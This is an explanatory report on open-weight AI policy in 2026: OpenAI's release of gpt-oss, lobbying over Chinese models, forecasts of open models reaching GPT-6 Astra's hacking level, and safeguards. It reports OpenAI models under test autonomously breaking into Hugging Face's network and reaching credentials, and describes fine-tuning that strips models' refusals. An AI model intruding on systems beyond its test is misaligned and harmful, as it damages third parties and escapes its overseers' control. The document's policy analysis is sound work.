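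Ball's argument relies on an effect that Altman had described to the board in 2022, that a free model makes it harder for other developers to raise money. Altman had presented this as an advantage of OpenAI giving a model away, while Ball presented it as a danger of Chinese companies doing so. Altman was referring only to new competitors, however, and Ball to investment across the whole industry. If Ball is right, gpt-oss also slowed AI development slightly.

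Ball is probably right that free competitors push prices down, but that need not stop investment altogether. People need chips to run open models too, and Forlini noted that Nvidia, which sells them, expects to gain customers as such models spread. Developers can also earn money from open weights. For example, Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

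David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Ball had given him some grounds for this claim. Ball predicted that the administration would want to ban Chinese models, but wrote that it would not need to. It could create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off" by warning that the models might contain backdoors, or hidden ways to take control of a system. Dellinger read this as advice, and thought Ball was mainly worried about OpenAI's income. He was just as critical of Sacks, who opposes most AI regulation and reportedly holds nearly 500 stakes in companies connected to AI.

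Ball was posting under his own name, so his views aren't necessarily OpenAI's policy. Reports of the company's lobbying are better evidence of its position. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two rivals were lobbying for a shared agenda. They wanted government reviews of new models to also cover competitors such as Meta, and they were raising alarms about Chinese open-source models. Later in July, according to Latent Space, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on open models, above all Chinese ones, citing theft of intellectual property, safety and national security.

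OpenAI's public statements were milder. A few days before the Times report, a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a "coherent national framework" under which the government could evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained how open weights would fit into such a framework. Brockman told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini took this as opposition to a ban, though Brockman avoided saying so directly. OpenAI also signed an industry letter in favour of open weights after the letter's launch.

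OpenAI could have opposed a ban and still lobbied for other restrictions. Mandatory reviews before release, for example, would keep open models legal but make them slower and more expensive to publish. The accounts of the lobbying leave unclear which restrictions OpenAI asked for. A test that every frontier model must pass would also bind OpenAI, while a rule aimed at open weights would mostly bind its competitors. Sacks's accusation fits a rule aimed at open weights much better.

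A Reddit post that Latent Space also relayed claimed that OpenAI's management had refused to join an Nvidia-led alliance for open AI security, and that this had annoyed some employees. The claim is weakly sourced and deserves little weight. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide", and Anil Dash had said something similar about him in early 2025.

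### Altman's position in October 2026

In a POLITICO interview published on 4 October 2026, Altman argued for "lighter-touch" regulation and said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, quoted him as refusing to trade those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But Altman would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

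Altman also warned that too many restrictions in the name of safety could leave a few companies, or a single country, with far too much power, according to InoSMI's Russian translation of the interview, *Потеря контроля* (2026). He rejected the view that the dangers of AI justify leaving it to a single company, which would then distribute the benefits. He called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). This is his most principled argument for wide access, and supporters of open weights often make it too.

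In a condensed Chinese version of the interview, Huxiu (2026) reported that Altman supports limits and testing requirements for frontier models but opposes licensing for models a generation or two behind, even if some harm results. This is less of a change than it may seem, because the licences he proposed to Congress in 2023 were meant for the most powerful models. Altman presented this distinction as a disagreement with Anthropic, but an Anthropic spokesperson told POLITICO that the company's proposed rules also cover only frontier models.

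Under Altman's rule, anyone could publish a model like gpt-oss without a licence. An open model that caught up with the frontier would face the same limits as OpenAI's own products, but its developers would find them harder to meet because they can't recall a model after releasing its weights. The rule would also let OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4 or o3, which were both well over a generation behind by October 2026. No law prevents OpenAI from doing so now, but it has released neither model's weights.

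## What does the reversal imply for the safety debate over open weights?

Mowshowitz expected supporters of open models to quote "the wrong side of history" at anyone who argued for caution. Its value as evidence depends on what Altman meant, and he never said. If he meant it as a moral judgment, he was saying that OpenAI had done wrong by keeping its models to itself. People could say that about a harmless model or a dangerous one, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

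Altman may instead have been predicting that open models would win. On that reading, he disagreed with his co-founder Sutskever, who predicted in 2023 that everyone would soon see the folly of open-sourcing very powerful AI. But even a correct prediction about which models people will use wouldn't show how much harm those models will do. Alternatively, Altman may have been admitting that OpenAI made a business mistake by letting Meta and DeepSeek win over developers it could have had. That would fit the week in which he wrote the remark, but a policy that loses a company customers can still keep people safer.

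The prediction comes closest to being relevant. If equally capable open models are coming anyway, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding its own. But that has to be true of a particular model at a particular time, and finding out requires testing the models. Regardless of Altman's view of history, OpenAI relied on such tests when it decided to release gpt-oss.

### A baseline that rises

If other developers follow OpenAI in comparing a new model's risk with that of existing open models, small increases in risk can add up. In a hypothetical example, the best open model scores 40 on a measure of how much a model helps attackers, and developers agree to publish a model only if it scores at most 3 points above the best open model at the time. The first release scores 43, the next 46, and the tenth 70. Each release follows the rule and adds only a little risk, but attackers end up with a model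 that scores 30 points higher than the original best.

Something similar happened in the summer of 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and its weights on 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, ran both models on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 32%. A model that scored 30% would therefore have been well ahead of the best open model in early July, but by August its developer could have said it was slightly behind.

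But the developer would have had a point in August. An attacker who can download Kimi K3 gains little from a slightly weaker model, while withholding that model could deprive honest users of something useful. This argument works when an equally capable model is already available, but it doesn't justify releasing a model more capable than those available. It also treats other developers' releases as fixed, although those developers may be making the same argument.

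A fixed limit stops the drift. If the developers in the example also agreed never to publish a model that scored above 60, the seventh release, at 61, would break the rule. OpenAI's High threshold is a fixed limit because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, but it binds only OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

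### When might open models match Astra?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It was the first model to get that rating. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

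OpenAI released Astra two days later, after delaying parts of the model's development to strengthen its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was trained to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors users, stops suspicious tasks and limits access to the most advanced hacking abilities. If OpenAI published the weights, only the trained refusals would remain, and its own team had removed almost all such refusals from gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore could not have justified an open release of Astra under its own rules.

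Other developers may eventually publish a model as capable as Astra. The research group Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. With that lag, an open model would match Astra, which was released on 3 September, in early January 2027. Estimates of the lag in hacking skills alone are mostly longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

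| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag | Open model at Astra's level, if the lag holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | Early January 2027 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | January to early April 2027 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | March to early April 2027 |

The dates assume that the lag will hold, and there are reasons to doubt that. An index of general ability averages many skills, so a model can catch up on most of them without catching up on hacking. AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

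By July, Kimi K3 had not matched the most capable closed models. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while those models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a newer test to check.

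The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. This is plausible because a developer that distills a closed model can train only on that model's output, and closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking.

But open models can also catch up faster in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model's overall ability to a closed model released in December 2025, six months earlier, and its hacking ability to one released in February 2026, four months earlier. The four-month general lag is therefore a poor guide to when open models will reach Astra's level at hacking, and could be too short or too long.

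Attackers don't need a model as capable as Astra to do damage. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. In late October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Those flaws were no longer secret, so this capability falls short of Critical.

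The timing also depends on what developers choose to publish. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking.

### The case for open weights

Kimi K3 and talk of banning Chinese models led American technology companies to defend open weights together. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), is dated 24 July. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August. A version from later that month lists about 270, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not sign.

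Much of the letter is about cost, competition and control over one's own data, but it also makes a case on safety. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that outside researchers can examine an open model and help fix it, whereas closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect many people.

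The signatories compare this to open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly sound. Programmers who find a flaw in open-source code can usually read the code, write a fix and expect careful users to install it. Researchers can't yet read a model's weights in the same way, and someone who wants a model without safeguards has no reason to install a repaired version. But open weights let researchers run experiments that would need the developer's permission on a closed model, and AISI itself depends on such access for some of its safety work.

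The best evidence that defenders need open models came the week before the letter. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal data and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. They then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so no sensitive data had to leave the company, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

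On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, which it had been running through a cybersecurity test (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). So the danger came from closed models that their own developer was testing, and an open Chinese model helped the victim.

The case partly supports the letter. GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the attack after other AI-assisted monitoring had detected it. Developers of closed models could also loosen restrictions for trusted defenders, as OpenAI plans to do with Astra, though defenders would still have to send their data to someone else. Because OpenAI controlled the models, it could pause some training and tighten its safeguards afterwards. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted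 models".

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew the broader lesson that once a system stops one attack, it can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He said a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal group can.

### Anthropic's case for mandatory tests

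Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or a foreign army.

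He wants the government to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to exempt weaker ones. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The Hugging Face case can't resolve the question for biology, because a company can repair a network in days.

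Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations that Anthropic was trying to shield its closed models from competition. Amodei's proposal leaves room for that suspicion because it doesn't define what an open model would have to do to pass the tests. A closed model as capable as Astra might pass because of its safeguards, while an open one with the same abilities failed. The rule could then work much like a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei anticipated this objection and said the tests should decide whether developers can make such models safe. He also acknowledged that the testing would have to be global and include China, which makes it much harder to achieve.

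The two sides' positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" and says little about models with Astra's abilities, while Anthropic would not restrict most open models. Altman's October position on frontier models was close to Amodei's, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

### What safeguards can do

An open model's chances of passing such tests depend on safeguards that survive its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods and lists 16 unsolved problems. Users can switch off filters that sit outside the model. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, as people have already done with thousands of open text models. With enough data and training, an attacker can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work too difficult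 or expensive.

The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Several studies greatly reduced models' knowledge of hazardous biology this way, and one filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had little effect, which Casper and colleagues took as a sign that the details of the filtering matter. They were less sure that filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

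Developers can also offer a model through their own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, and the British and American testers published their first results four days before the weights were due. The delay gives a developer time to change its mind, but this helps only if it is willing to act on what testers find. After release, researchers can try to trace copies and modified versions. This helps them measure harm, but they can't recall the copies. gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when the survey was written.

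Some of the harm is already happening. According to the survey, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tests that cover only catastrophic risks from hacking or biology would miss this.

### US policy in December 2026

The Trump administration considered much harsher measures than it adopted. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reported that officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies working with Chinese developers of open models. After an industry outcry, they turned to making American models more competitive. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described the resulting position, in which the White House defended open weights but accused Moonshot of using distillation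 to copy Anthropic's technology. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted the Chinese developers over distillation, but had taken narrower steps such as limiting government purchases.

The administration also set up voluntary reviews of advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covered only closed models and included a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that this left out the Chinese releases that worried Washington most. This is odd from a safety point of view, since a developer can still withdraw a closed model if the review misses something. Officials told companies they might extend the framework to open weights,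 according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The White House did not publish the text, so outsiders can't easily check whether the framework now covers them.

Even a stricter government would have limited power over foreign weights that anyone can download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) called for the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that developers would have an alternative to Chinese ones. On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, still worried about restrictions, was asking lawmakers to protect access, citing lower costs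 among the benefits.
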